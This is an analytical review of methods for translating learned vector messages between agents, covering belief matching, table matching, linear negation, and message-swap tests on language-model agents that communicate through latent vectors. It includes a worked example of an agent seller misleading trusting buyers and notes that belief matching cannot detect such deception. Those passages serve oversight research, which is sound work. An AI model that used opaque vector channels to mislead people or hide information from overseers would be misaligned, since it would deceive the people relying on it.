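Belief matching earns the highest reward of the three translation methods. It closes a third of the gap in reward between random translation and two agents with a common language, while co-occurrence translation closes a quarter. Andreas and colleagues see a clear benefit in the overall driving results, but acknowledge that completion rates are roughly the same for all the agents. They go further in the caption to their results, claiming that translation has a higher success rate than the baselines, although belief matching and co-occurrence translation both completed 67% of games. The talk's chart shows only the rewards.

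The paper does not explain how the game calculates the reward, so the extra 0.05 could come from quicker trips, fewer collisions or something else.

The replay tests translation only from people to agents. The recorded driver doesn't react to the agent's vectors, so translating them into English could not have changed the outcome, although the chart in the talk labels these results with a double-headed arrow between neuralese and English. In none of the paper's experiments does a person drive while reading an agent's translated messages, which is the situation its opening example suggests.

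It is also unclear how much of the remaining shortfall is due to translation. Two agents can adjust to each other's moves, but a recorded driver cannot adjust to an agent's, so even a perfect translator might fall short of 1.93. The recordings also include failed games, since human pairs completed only 77% of theirs. If a game counts as complete only when both cars arrive, no agent can succeed with a recorded driver who never reached the goal.

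Random translation is a weak baseline because a random vector may tell the agent that the junction is free when it isn't, which is probably worse than no message. A fairer comparison would include an agent that drives with the same recordings but receives no messages. If it earned about 1.5, most of the apparent benefit of translation would come from not being misled. Silence also matters in the translated games, because people spoke at only a few steps, while the agents had trained with a message at every step. Andreas and colleagues don't say what the agent receives when the recorded person says nothing.

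### Why completion rates barely move

When every human message is replaced with a random vector, the agent's completion rate is still 0.64, compared with only 0.71 for two agents who share a code. This is probably because most messages in a driving game don't affect whether the cars arrive. With random starts and goals, some pairs of routes never cross and others cross at different times, so a mistranslation does no harm. When the cars do meet, one message at the junction may decide the result, and translating every other message correctly doesn't help if that one is wrong.

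In a reference game, by contrast, the outcome of every round depends on a single message, so a better translator could improve the score in any round.

Some failures also have little to do with language. Two agents that fully understand each other still fail to complete 29% of their games, more than human pairs do. The completion rate depends on both message quality and the agents' ability to find their way, and translation can improve only message quality. Messages that depend on earlier steps are also harder to translate, because the translator looks only at the speaker's current state.

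### What a hundred games can show

The paper reports neither error bars nor the number of replays for the driving game. If each of the 100 test games supplied one replay, a completion rate of 0.67 would have a standard error of 0.047 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.58 to 0.76. The rates for random translation and for two agents both fall within this range. Each method would need about 2,000 independent games for a difference of 0.03 to equal two standard errors.

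Using the same recordings for every method makes the comparison more sensitive, because an especially hard game then counts against all of them. But a difference of 0.03 is three games in a hundred. Even if only three games had different outcomes and all three favoured belief matching, a split at least as lopsided would occur by chance one time in four. Each game has two drivers, so there could have been 200 replays and a difference of six. If only six replays differed and all favoured belief matching, a split at least as lopsided would occur by chance 3% of the time. If seven favoured it and one favoured the other method, the difference would still be six, but the chance would rise to 7%.

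The 0.05 difference in reward between belief matching and co-occurrence translation is no more reliable. Suppose a completed game earns just 1 more than a failed one and rewards don't otherwise vary. With a third of games failing, the standard deviation is 0.47 per game, and the standard error of the difference between two separate sets of 100 games is 0.066, which is larger than the difference itself. Under the same assumptions, the 0.19 gap between belief matching and random translation would be nearly three standard errors, though fewer if rewards varied more.

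The belief test gives better evidence, because one game provides several messages to guess from. In the human-to-agent direction, belief matching scored 0.61 and co-occurrence translation 0.45. The 100 test games contain about 520 human messages, and if each counts as a separate trial, this lead is more than five standard errors. Messages from one game share the same drivers and roads, so they aren't fully independent, but the lead would still be 2.3 standard errors if each game counted as only one trial. For translation into English, the scores were 0.57 and 0.45, and the same calculation gives a lead of between 1.7 and 3.9 standard errors, perhaps more, since agents can generate as many test messages as anyone wants. Belief matching therefore probably conveys more about a driver's state than co-occurrence translation does, but whether it leads to better driving remains open.

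Existing software is enough to settle that. Andreas, Dragan and Klein released the driving records and the game server along with their code, so another group could repeat the replays with error bars and add an agent that hears nothing. The server would also be a starting point for live games in which a person reads the agent's translated messages and can respond to them. At the original rate of $0.25 per player, paying people for 2,000 such games would cost $500 per translation method.

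## Comparing messages across many scenes, and finding negation in the vectors

Belief matching doesn't use an actual listener's responses, and it relies on records of what speakers say, which were sparse in the driving game. In their 2017 follow-up, Andreas and Klein matched meanings more directly. They kept a message fixed, changed the scene, and recorded which objects the trained listener picked out each time.

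In Andreas and Klein's game, the speaker sees a scene of 1 to 20 objects, some of them marked as targets. The listener sees the same objects without the marks and must find the targets. The speaker is a network called the encoder, which compresses the scene and the marks into a message of 64 numbers. The listener is a second network, the decoder, which takes the message and the features of one object at a time and predicts whether that object is a target. The two were trained together on randomly generated scenes, without any language, until they made almost no mistakes.

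FitzGerald, Artzi and Zettlemoyer (2013) collected the human messages for *Learning Distributions over Logical Forms for Referring Expression Generation*. They showed paid workers photographs of small objects, some of them circled, and asked the workers to complete the sentence "Please pick up ..." as if instructing a robot. The version Andreas and Klein used has 4,170 expressions for 273 scenes. Each expression comes with a logical form, a formula that a computer can evaluate in any scene. The formula for "everything but squares" is true of any object that is not square.

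### Why one scene is not enough

Two messages that identify the targets correctly will always agree in the scene that prompted them, whatever they mean. One of FitzGerald and colleagues' scenes has 11 objects, and 20 people described the same circled set. Seven listed the four colours in the set, eight excluded the other objects by their colours, and one excluded whatever was "triangular or blue". All of these descriptions select the same objects in that photograph, but they differ on objects that it does not contain:

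| Expression | Purple cube | Brown cube | Red triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The green, red, orange and yellow toys" | no | no | yes |
| "Everything that is not brown or blue" | yes | no | yes |
| "All objects that are not triangular or blue" | yes | yes | no |

Andreas and Klein therefore built a table like this for every message. They gave the decoder the original vector with other scenes from the dataset, one at a time, and recorded its decision on every object. For the human expression, they evaluated the logical form in the same scenes. Comparing the tables is a practical way to compare truth conditions. Expressions that are worded differently but mean the same thing produce identical tables, as with "not the red squares" and "not red or not square", an example from their talk. As with belief matching, though, two different meanings look identical if no sampled scene distinguishes them.

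Later work showed that success in the original scene can be misleading. In Mu and Goodman's *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021), a teacher network described a shape such as a red triangle to a student network looking at the same pictures, and the student classified 98% of the pictures correctly. When the two networks saw different pictures of the same kinds of shape, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. The messages probably described details of particular pictures. Andreas and Klein's network was less able to describe such details because it received lists of attributes instead of pixels.

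### How often the tables agree

Andreas and Klein compared the decoder's table for each message with the predictions of three theories. The human theory's predictions come from the logical form that people used most often for the original scene. Under the literal theory, a message applies only to objects that exactly match one of the original targets, as if it listed them. The random theory's predictions are guesses.

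| Theory | Objects | Whole scenes | Whole tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Literal | 74% | 27% | 5% |
| Human | 92% | 63% | 35% |

The human theory does far better than the literal one, so the vectors probably express general rules that often resemble human descriptions. Training corrected the decoder only on objects from the scene that prompted the message, so its decisions about other objects are generalisations, and it could have generalised in ways that no person would.

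The disagreements also seem to cluster in certain messages. If each scene independently had a 63% chance of matching, only 25% of tables with three scenes would match completely, and 10% of tables with five. Andreas and Klein don't say how many scenes a table contains, but unless it is only two or three, a complete match in 35% of tables means that some vectors agree with the human expression in almost every scene and others differ from it repeatedly.

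Some of those differences may be human-like. In the scene with 11 objects, the most common logical form lists four colours, and six people used it. A vector that meant "not brown or blue" would count as a mismatch, although eight people excluded the same objects by colour. Comparing each vector with all 20 expressions would show how often the network's messages match a less common human strategy.

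The test set may be small. FitzGerald and colleagues set aside 43 scenes for testing. If Andreas and Klein used the same ones, 35% is 15 messages and 5% is two. That is still a clear lead over the literal theory, but the 35% could easily be off by several points.

### One negation, step by step

Matching tables also makes it possible to look for grammar in the vectors. If two vectors match "red" and "not red", they are an example of negation in the agents' code, although nobody taught the agents a word for "not". Andreas and Klein collected such pairs and asked whether a single operation turns the first vector of every pair into the second. They allowed only a linear map, which makes each number in the new vector a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one. For 64 numbers, the map N is a grid of 4,096 weights, and they chose the weights that minimise the total squared error:

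N = arg min Σ ‖N f − f′‖²

Here f is the vector for an expression, f′ is the vector for its negation, and the sum runs over the training pairs. With so many weights, a good fit to these pairs would prove little, so the test uses other vectors. For "green squares", it goes as follows:

1. Find a vector f in the test data whose table matches "green squares".
2. Multiply it by N to get a new vector, which the encoder may never have produced.
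3. Give the new vector to the decoder in each scene and record which objects it accepts.
4. Compare these decisions with the logical form for "not green squares".

The decoder's decisions agreed with the negated formula for 97% of objects, 81% of scenes and 45% of whole tables, compared with 50%, 12% and 3% for the literal theory. A single operation fitted to some expressions therefore negates others fairly reliably. But the test covers only vectors that already match a known logical form, so it doesn't show what N does to the many messages with no exact human equivalent.

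When Andreas and Klein plotted the vectors in two dimensions, negation looked roughly like a reflection through a central point. A simple invented decoder shows why this might happen. Suppose a message has three numbers. The decoder adds the first if an object is red, the second if it is square, and the third in every case, and it accepts the object if the total is positive. The message (1, 1, −1.5) then means "red squares", and reversing every sign gives its negation:

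| Object | Total for (1, 1, −1.5) | Total for (−1, −1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 0.5, accept | −0.5, reject |
| Red circle | −0.5, reject | 0.5, accept |
| Blue square | −0.5, reject | 0.5, accept |
| Blue circle | −1.5, reject | 1.5, accept |

A decoder that makes yes-or-no decisions this way needs to learn almost nothing extra to handle negation. The real decoder is more complicated, so the result was not inevitable, but linear negation may come more from the form of the task than from anything like a word for "not". If the random target sets used in training came from rules such as "everything but the squares", the task also already contained some of the logic.

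### Joining two messages

Andreas and Klein then looked for disjunction ("or") and conjunction ("and"). The English word "and" can also express a disjunction, as in "the blue and red items", which covers everything that is blue or red. For each operation, they fitted one linear map M so that M f + M f′ would be close to the vector for the combined expression, where f and f′ are the vectors for the two expressions being combined.

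| Operation | Theory | Objects | Whole scenes | Whole tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjunction | Literal | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| | Logical form | 92% | 54% | 19% |
| Conjunction | Literal | 81% | 19% | 1% |
| | Logical form | 90% | 56% | 37% |

The results for whole tables give much better evidence that the combined vectors mean what they should than the percentages for objects do. For conjunction, the literal theory predicts 81% of decisions about objects, only nine points fewer than the logical form, but it almost never gets a whole table right.

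Andreas and Klein conclude that these operations are not linear everywhere, and the invented decoder suggests one reason. Suppose "red" is (1, 0, −0.5) and "square" is (0, 1, −0.5). A linear map that adds the two vectors and multiplies the third number of the sum by 1.5 gives (1, 1, −1.5), which correctly means "red squares". But the same map turns "not red" and "not square" into (−1, −1, 1.5), which means "not red or not square" instead of "neither red nor square". If negation is exactly a change of sign, no linear map can work for both conjunctions of plain attributes and conjunctions of their negations, because reversing the signs of both inputs always reverses the sign of the output.

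More flexible operations have not solved the problem for other codes. In Mu and Goodman's experiments, a teacher agent sent a student agent sequences of symbols that described sets of shapes, and small language models learned to combine the messages for two concepts into a message for their conjunction or disjunction. For combinations left out of training, the student classified 65% to 70% of objects correctly using the models' messages, compared with 84% to 86% using the teacher's own messages and 56% using the teacher's message for the most similar concept. The code was irregular, with the message for yellow triangles combining symbols from the messages for "yellow" and "triangle", while the message for green triangles used symbols from the message for "green" but none from the one for "triangle".

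### What table matching requires

Unlike belief matching, table matching doesn't assume that the listener reasons by Bayes' rule or depend on how often speakers send each message. Rare expressions therefore cause no difficulty, and the method can also test vectors that no speaker has sent, such as N f.

However, every human expression needs a logical form. FitzGerald and colleagues labelled some expressions by hand and most of the rest with a trained parser, which got about 5% wrong. A logical form also gives only the literal meaning, so the comparison leaves out whatever a human listener would infer from the choice of words, even though it uses a real listener for the agents' messages.

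The method also needs a decoder that anyone can run on new inputs, and scenes that can change while the message still makes sense. The driving game would make both requirements hard to meet. An agent that receives a vector chooses a move but doesn't report where it thinks the other car is, so a table of its moves would show behaviour instead of belief. And a message about entering a junction may make no sense on a road without one.

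A program can search for a formula where no human expressions exist. Mu and Andreas (*Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, 2020) recorded which inputs activated a single neuron, then looked for the combination of labelled concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matched the record. There are too many combinations to try, so the search extends only the most promising ones at each step. La Rosa and Gilpin (*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, 2025) found a way to compute the best formula for neurons in image networks. Where concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the earlier explanations were not the best available.

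### Negation and changed contexts in language models

Language models also represent negation in their internal vectors, but apparently in a different way. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions containing "not". In Gemma 3 12B, adding "not" shifted the internal vector at the end of the question in much the same direction each time. The shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean shift, where 1 would be an identical direction. Subtracting the mean shift brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

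Adding a shared shift to a vector differs from reflecting it. Reflecting a vector twice returns it to where it started, as a double negation should, while adding the same shift twice moves it further away. Andreas and Klein's map also produces a message for everything outside the original set, whereas a language model has to give one alternative, such as "Paris". Models often fail to do this. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer to about 40% of the negated questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna to 52%.

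Researchers disagree about how the alternative answer arises. Yoon and colleagues found that the models suppress the original answer and promote a favoured one of the same kind. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." in two other models. They also found suppression, but concluded that the models mainly construct a representation of the negated phrase, such as one that promotes "solid" for "not gas". The word "not" favours no answer by itself, so a model can't reach the right one by adding up the effects of the individual words.

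The scope of a negation, the part of the sentence it applies to, is even harder. Andreas and Klein's map negates a whole message, so it doesn't show how a vector distinguishes "green objects that are not triangles" from "everything but green triangles". In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) extracted vectors from prompts that demonstrated a task and inserted them into prompts without demonstrations. Vectors for finding the negating word worked in 80% to 90% of cases at best, but vectors for identifying its scope worked in only 0% to 50%.

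Moving a vector into a new context can also produce a false positive. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) moved activations from prompts about adding times into prompts about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but activations from other subtraction prompts raised it by 1.34, so the rise was not evidence that the activations carried an instruction to add. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) and *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) use the reverse test, which keeps the receiver's context fixed and swaps the message. Table matching would benefit from a similar control. Comparing each vector with human expressions for unrelated scenes would show how much of the 92% agreement on objects comes from patterns that many expressions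 share.

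## When the calculated belief is not the listener's belief

The belief distribution β(z, x_b) describes an ideal Bayesian listener who knows exactly how speakers behave. A real listener may believe something else. Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that neither people nor neural agents generally compute such a distribution. They cite earlier work that modelled both as Bayesian reasoners, including the betting experiments of Frank and colleagues.

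*Translating Neuralese* relies on two assumptions to connect the ideal listener to the real one. The players earn the same reward, so a speaker gains nothing by misleading its partner. They also share a policy, so a listener can know how its partner speaks from how it would speak itself. If either assumption fails, the formula still produces a belief, but it may be one that no player holds.

*Emergent Communication* describes a way to measure the gap between calculated and actual beliefs for listeners that output a probability for every possible object. Researchers freeze the speaker and train a new listener on its messages until the listener stops improving. The new listener stands in for the ideal one, and the original listener's extra loss estimates how far its beliefs are from ideal. In the usual training setup, two agents could agree on a code for the objects they trained on and still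 understand each other poorly on new ones. The driving agents output only values for actions, so the procedure would need changes to work on them.

### Messages that nobody uses

An agent can send informative messages to a partner that ignores them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on games with random payoffs. Each round, both agents see a new table listing each agent's reward for every combination of actions, exchange messages, and then act simultaneously. Because the two agents' rewards differ, their interests only partly coincide.

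The messages looked meaningful, and in one pair an agent clearly signalled its next action. Lowe and colleagues measured this with the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which is zero when the message gives no clue to the action. They then trained new pairs with scrambled messages, so that each agent received a random message whatever its partner sent.

| Actions available | Mutual information, normal | Mutual information, scrambled | Reward, normal | Reward, scrambled | Normal games where changing the message had almost no effect |
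|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.63 | 1.60 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 99.9% |

Agents whose messages never arrived still announced their actions just as clearly and earned just as much. The announcements were a by-product of the agents' design, in which the same network layer fed both the choice of action and the choice of message. For the agents to act well, that layer had to separate situations by the action they required, and the messages then reflected the same separation. When acting and speaking used separate networks, the mutual information between messages and actions in the smallest game fell to 0.03.

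The partners had little reason to listen, because they could already tell from the payoffs what the other agent would probably do. Lowe and colleagues trained another network to predict an agent's action, and it was not significantly less accurate when the message was removed from its input.

Belief matching does not detect such a case. Since both agents see the payoffs, an ideal listener already knows the speaker's state, and no message can change its beliefs. Every phrase therefore gets a perfect score of zero, and the translator returns whichever one it checks first. If the researchers left the payoffs out of the listener's context, the vectors would appear informative, and the method might choose "I'll take the first action". That phrase would correctly describe what the vector indicates, but it would mislead readers into thinking the partner relies on the vector.

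A listener can also ignore a message that contains information it lacks. Suppose a car has learned to wait three steps at every junction, whatever message it receives. An ideal listener would still infer from the other car's vector that the other car is crossing, so the translation "crossing now" would score as well as before.

Lowe and colleagues do not claim that this failure is common, but they suspect it can occur whenever actions and messages share layers. The agents in *Translating Neuralese* also produce both with one network. They must have used the messages in the colour and bird games, because they scored far above chance. It is less clear whether they did in the driving game, because many of the vectors sent far from a junction may have no effect on the other car.

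### Partners who succeed with opposite readings

Even partners who depend on each other's messages may use them differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied one of Lewis's signalling games, in which the sender sees a red or green light and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Both earn +1 if the action suits the light and −1 if it doesn't. Neither agent knows the rule in advance, the sender never sees the action, and the receiver never sees the light. The agents take turns as sender and receiver.

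Suppose the correct rule is to open the switch on red and close it on green. The following two agents never make a mistake:

| | Sends on red | Sends on green | On hearing A | On hearing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | A | B | Closes | Opens |
| Second agent | B | A | Opens | Closes |

When the first agent sees red, it sends A, and the second agent correctly opens the switch. But the first agent would have closed the switch if it had received A itself. If it assumes that its partner responds to A as it would, it will wrongly learn from the reward that closing the switch is right on red.

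Kondylidis and colleagues counted how often the receiver did what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal. They ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds to learn a code and another 10,000 after a change of partners. The rewards below are averages at the end of each phase.

| Agents | Reward before the change | Same reading before | Reward after the change | Same reading after |
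|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, then joined by a third | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Three, then joined by a fourth | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three, two of whom could play each other only after the change | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The figure of 0.49 comes mostly from two kinds of run. In about 40% of runs the partners always read the signals the same way, and in another 40% they never did. The rewards did not distinguish the two kinds until a third agent joined. Pairs with a shared reading then adapted to the newcomer, while pairs with opposite readings generally did not, even after 10,000 more rounds.

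Three agents who all play each other avoid the problem because they have to share one code. With two agents, the first only has to send in a way that fits how the second receives, and the second can use a different code to send messages back. With three, the first and second must both send in a way that fits how the third receives, so they have to send alike. The same holds for every other pair, so all three send alike, and each receives in the way that fits this common code. If two of the agents never play each other, some of these constraints disappear and two codes can survive.

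Belief matching assumes that the agents share a policy, which is false when two agents give the same signal opposite meanings. If researchers pool both agents' records, A occurs equally often on red and green, so the calculated belief is split evenly between the two colors and the signal appears to mean nothing. Fitting a separate model to each agent solves this. The method then correctly translates A as "red" when it comes from the first agent and "green" when it comes from the second.

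A misunderstanding is harder to detect when a person and an agent communicate through a translator. For example, a new driver might misread the translation "proceed" as an instruction, nearly crash, and learn after a few games to wait on hearing it. The team's rewards would then make the translation look good, but the next driver would make the same mistake. Testing each dictionary with people who have not practised with it would reveal the problem, much as the third agent did.

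### A seller who exaggerates

When interests conflict, the speaker may want the listener to be wrong. Suppose a seller knows whether an item is good and the buyer does not. Half of the items are good. The seller says "good" of every good item and of 80% of the bad ones. An ideal listener who hears "good" calculates:

p(good item | "good") = 0.5 · 1 / (0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.8) = 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

After the message, the ideal listener's belief that the item is good is still only slightly above 0.50, while a buyer who trusts the seller has a belief close to 1. If a good item is worth $10 and a bad one nothing, the ideal listener would pay at most $5.56, but a trusting buyer might pay $9 and lose $3.44 on average.

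Now suppose the seller is a neural agent that sends a vector instead of the word "good", and the phrase list comes from honest people.

| Phrase | Belief that the item is good | KL divergence from the belief after the vector |
|---|---|---|
| "It's good" | 0.99 | 1.37 |
| "Hard to say" | 0.50 | 0.006 |
| "It's bad" | 0.01 | 1.88 |

Belief matching translates the vector as "hard to say". A cautious buyer needs this translation because it conveys how strong the message is as evidence. But it would mislead someone who wants to know how the agent affects its customers. If those customers are trusting and pay whenever the vector arrives, "it's good" better describes its effect on them.

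The result also depends on how honest the people in the records were. If human sellers exaggerate as much as the agent, "it's good" also produces a belief of 0.56, so it scores zero, which is a perfect translation. Someone who takes the phrase at face value will still overpay, just as they would with a human seller, because they don't know how weak a sign of quality it is in this market.

Bayes' rule uses the frequency of each message in each state, whether or not the message is true, so it doesn't require honest speakers. Cooperation matters because it justifies treating the calculated belief as the listener's belief. Sellers and buyers don't share a policy, so a buyer can't infer how often sellers exaggerate from what it would say itself. It would have to learn this from experience.

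*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) separately defines lying, deception and damage, the elements of this example. Lying depends on messages having accepted meanings, deception depends on how the audience interprets them, and damage depends on the consequences. Calling a bad item "good" is a lie to any buyer who speaks English, but it deceives only a buyer who believes it, and harms only one who then pays too much. A vector has no accepted meaning, and β does not model a credulous audience, so belief matching by itself cannot identify a lie or a deception.

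Trusting buyers are common enough to matter. *Information Asymmetry and Deception* describes an experiment in which an investor sent money to a partner, and the amount was multiplied by a number only the partner knew. The partner could tell the investor anything about this number before deciding how to divide the money. Two-thirds of partners sent a false message, and almost half of investors believed what they heard.

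Other listeners err in the opposite direction. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews experiments on cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and not binding. Some receivers give biased messages too much weight, while others discount information too heavily, so no single correction to β would turn it into a typical listener's belief. Researchers are still studying whether language models have the same biases.

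### Swapping the message

The most direct way to find out whether a listener uses a message is to replace the message, keep everything else the listener sees the same, and watch what the listener does. Lowe and colleagues give an example in which correlation would miss that use. One agent always announces its action truthfully, and its partner always gives the best reply. Because the payoffs are random, the best reply to a given announcement varies from game to game. The announcement and the reply are therefore uncorrelated over many games, even though the partner depends on the announcement in every one. Changing the message within a single game reveals this dependence.

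In October 2026, Gazzaev and colleagues applied such a test to diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a whole passage instead of adding one word at a time. Two copies of a model worked on school science questions with eight possible answers. Each question depended on two facts, and each copy saw only one of them, mixed with four irrelevant statements. The copies communicated through small sets of vectors, and only one copy's answer counted.

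| Message the answering model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The message for this question | 80.8% |
| None | 72.6% |
| A message for a question with a different answer | 46.8% |

The 34-point difference between the first and last rows shows that the message's content matters. If the vectors had helped only by giving the model something extra to process, a message for another question would have worked equally well. The wrong messages were also much worse than no message, so the model evidently relied on them more than on its own partial evidence.

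The swap does not show whether a message conveys the missing fact or just "the answer is C", because either kind would help on its own question and hurt on another. The second possibility is real here because Gazzaev and colleagues had trained the part that writes the messages to preserve the correct answer.

Gazzaev and colleagues made a more selective swap in a simpler task. They changed one fact that only the sender could see and gave the receiver the resulting message. The receiver gave the answer that fitted the new fact in 72.9% of cases, the same as its accuracy with unaltered messages. In another task, with a larger model, the receiver did so every time. The two messages differed only because of that fact, so the receiver's new answer must have depended on information about it.

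Researchers could test translations the same way. If belief matching translates one vector as "going in intersection" and another as "at goal", then replacing the first vector with the second should make a waiting car more likely to drive on. If the car behaves the same way after both, either it doesn't use the information or the translations are wrong.

Swapping a message for another one is a better test of whether its content matters than removing it. Lowe and colleagues warned that a neural network may fail on an input unlike any it has trained on, such as a row of zeros, even if the real messages contain nothing useful. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, found an example in a system where language models pass each other the internal record of the text they have processed. On medical exam questions, replacing this record with zeros lowered the receiver's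 accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, but replacing it with the record for a different question lowered it by only 0.4. Almost all of the apparent benefit therefore came from receiving a normal record, even one for the wrong question.

Comparing a message with no message can also hide an effect. Zhang and Emu tested a similar system on school mathematics. Compared with no message, the right message lowered accuracy by 1.00 point, and a message from another problem lowered it by 6.17. The 5.17-point difference shows that the receiver did use the content, but the disruption of receiving any message cancelled the benefit. The receiver also did about as well with a message it had generated for itself, so useful content doesn't always require a second agent.

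The choice of replacement message also affects the result. Gazzaev and colleagues deliberately took messages from questions with different answers, which probably did more harm than random messages would have. *LatBridge* (2026) describes swapping messages of similar length between tasks of the same type. Success still fell from 10.0% to 0.8% in one comparison and from 21.8% to 6.5% in another.

When a swap has no effect, the message may not convey the content, or the receiver may not need it. Cheng and colleagues separated these explanations by giving the sender a list of invented words that the receiver could not guess, then asking the receiver a four-option question about the list. In the system that had shown almost no effect on medical questions, accuracy was now 100% with the right record and about 11% with the wrong one, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because the receiver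 often gave the answer that fitted the wrong list. In another system, accuracy was about 23% with either record, so there was no sign that the message conveyed the content.

An experimenter could measure the buyers' belief, which β leaves out, by showing them the same items at different prices and switching the seller's message between "good" and "bad". If a buyer who only cares about the average return pays up to $9 after "good", the buyer must be about 90% sure that the item is good. The records of the seller's behaviour justify only 56%, so the seller has misled this buyer by about 34 percentage points.

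## What the phrase list and the state description leave out

Belief matching can fail even when the listener reasons exactly as the formula assumes. The method can only choose translations from the phrase list and can only interpret messages in terms of the given description of the speaker's state, but it still translates messages that fall outside either limit.

### When no phrase fits

The search always returns the phrase with the lowest score, even if no phrase on the list fits well. In their talk, Andreas and colleagues criticised co-occurrence translation with an example that pairs an agent's move from (0,3) to (1,4) with a person's "In the intersection". But belief matching would return the same phrase if the list held nothing more precise.

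The winning phrase's score shows how poor the match is. Suppose a speaker state consists of a car's present square and its next one, 60 such moves are equally likely, and 12 of them lie inside the intersection. The list contains only two phrases, "in the intersection", which people say during those 12 moves, and "ok", which they say equally often during all 60. With beliefs spread this evenly, the score of a phrase that covers every move the vector leaves open is the logarithm of the ratio of the number of moves the phrase leaves open to the number the vector leaves open.

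| What the agent's vector conveys | Best phrase | Its score | Score of silence | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move, (0,3) to (1,4) | "in the intersection" | ln 12 ≈ 2.48 | ln 60 ≈ 4.09 | 39% |
| Some move inside the intersection | "in the intersection" | 0 | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 | 100% |
| Some move outside it | "ok" | ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22 | ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22 | 0% |

"Silence" here is an imaginary phrase that people use equally often in every state. Its score equals the information in the vector, so comparing it with the phrase's score shows how much of that information the phrase keeps. The first two vectors get the same translation, but it matches only the second well.

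A threshold would let the translator answer "no translation". One natural choice is 0.5 nats, the score at which the guarantee on joint performance stops applying. This rejects the phrase in the first row and accepts the one in the second. It also accepts "ok" in the third row, even though "ok" conveys nothing, because the vector carried so little information. Requiring a phrase to keep at least half of the information would reject "ok". If silence scores close to zero, the translator should instead report that the vector conveys nothing about the speaker's state, which is different from English lacking a phrase for it.

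Someone studying the agents may still want to see the first translation, since "in the intersection" is true but incomplete. Printing "39%" beside it would be more useful than printing the phrase alone or withholding the translation.

Any threshold requires accurate scores, but the sampling algorithm's scores are inaccurate when it compares each state with a single distractor. In the first row, the distractor is another move inside the intersection only 11 times in 60. Each of those draws contributes ln 2 and the rest contribute nothing, so the estimated score averages 0.13 instead of 2.48, and the poor translation easily passes the threshold. In a game this small, a program can compare all 60 moves instead of sampling.

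### Plans, promises and earlier messages

That calculation put the car's next square into the speaker state, but the state description in the actual driving game omits it. The description gives the car's position, heading, goal and road map, but not what the driver has done, heard or decided. An agent's message can depend on these things through its memory vector, which the fitted model of its speech leaves out.

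Take "I will wait for you". Suppose that a car stands at the edge of the junction, and that in half of these cases its driver has agreed to let the other car pass. Agents send one vector when they are going to wait and another when they are going first. People have a phrase for each case, and also say "at the junction" in both. Here are the scores of the three phrases as translations of the waiting vector:

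| Phrase | State is position only | State includes the next move |
|---|---|---|
| "I will wait for you" | 0 | 0 |
| "At the junction" | 0 | 0.69 |
| "I'm going first" | 0 | infinite |

If the state description includes only position, all three phrases lead to the same belief, that the car is at the edge of the junction. The translator may therefore render a promise to wait as an announcement of going first and still get a perfect score. No threshold can catch this error, because neither the score nor the translation takes into account whether the car will wait or go.

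In a real game, plans usually correlate somewhat with position. Suppose that cars one square short of the edge wait 70% of the time and cars at the edge wait 30% of the time, with both positions equally common. "I will wait for you" still scores zero for the waiting vector, but "I'm going first" now scores 0.34, so the translator would not choose it. However, if people say "not there yet" 70% of the time from one square back and 30% of the time from the edge, that phrase also scores zero, and the method has no basis for preferring the promise to the remark about distance. The phrases "you first" and "following", which the method returned for one real driving message, may likewise reflect where yielding cars tend to be.

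For simplicity, Andreas and colleagues did not average over the agents' possible memories. Doing so would give a more accurate estimate of how often an agent sends each vector from each position. But the meaning would still leave out the plan, because the belief would cover only positions.

A better fix is to add the speaker's next move to the state. The records of both agents and people already include their moves, so this requires no new data, but it makes the existing data sparser. Adding both the previous move and the next one, with five options each, would multiply the driving game's possible inputs by 25, to about two million.

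Even then, a promise would look the same as a prediction. "I'm stopping" and "I will wait for you" both precede a stop, but only the second commits the driver to keep waiting if the other car is slow. Researchers could test an agent's commitment by delaying the other car and watching whether the agent waits, but they can't do this with a recorded human game.

Messages about the past raise a similar problem. In *It's About Time*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2023) studied reference games in which a target sometimes reappeared in a later round. Some of their agents had a network that processed the rounds in order. In at least 97% of training runs, these agents developed one or more messages that they used only for an object they had seen a set number of rounds earlier. Agents without this network never did. In one run, the sender used a single message for twelve different objects, but never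 on an object's first appearance, so the message evidently meant something like "same as last time".

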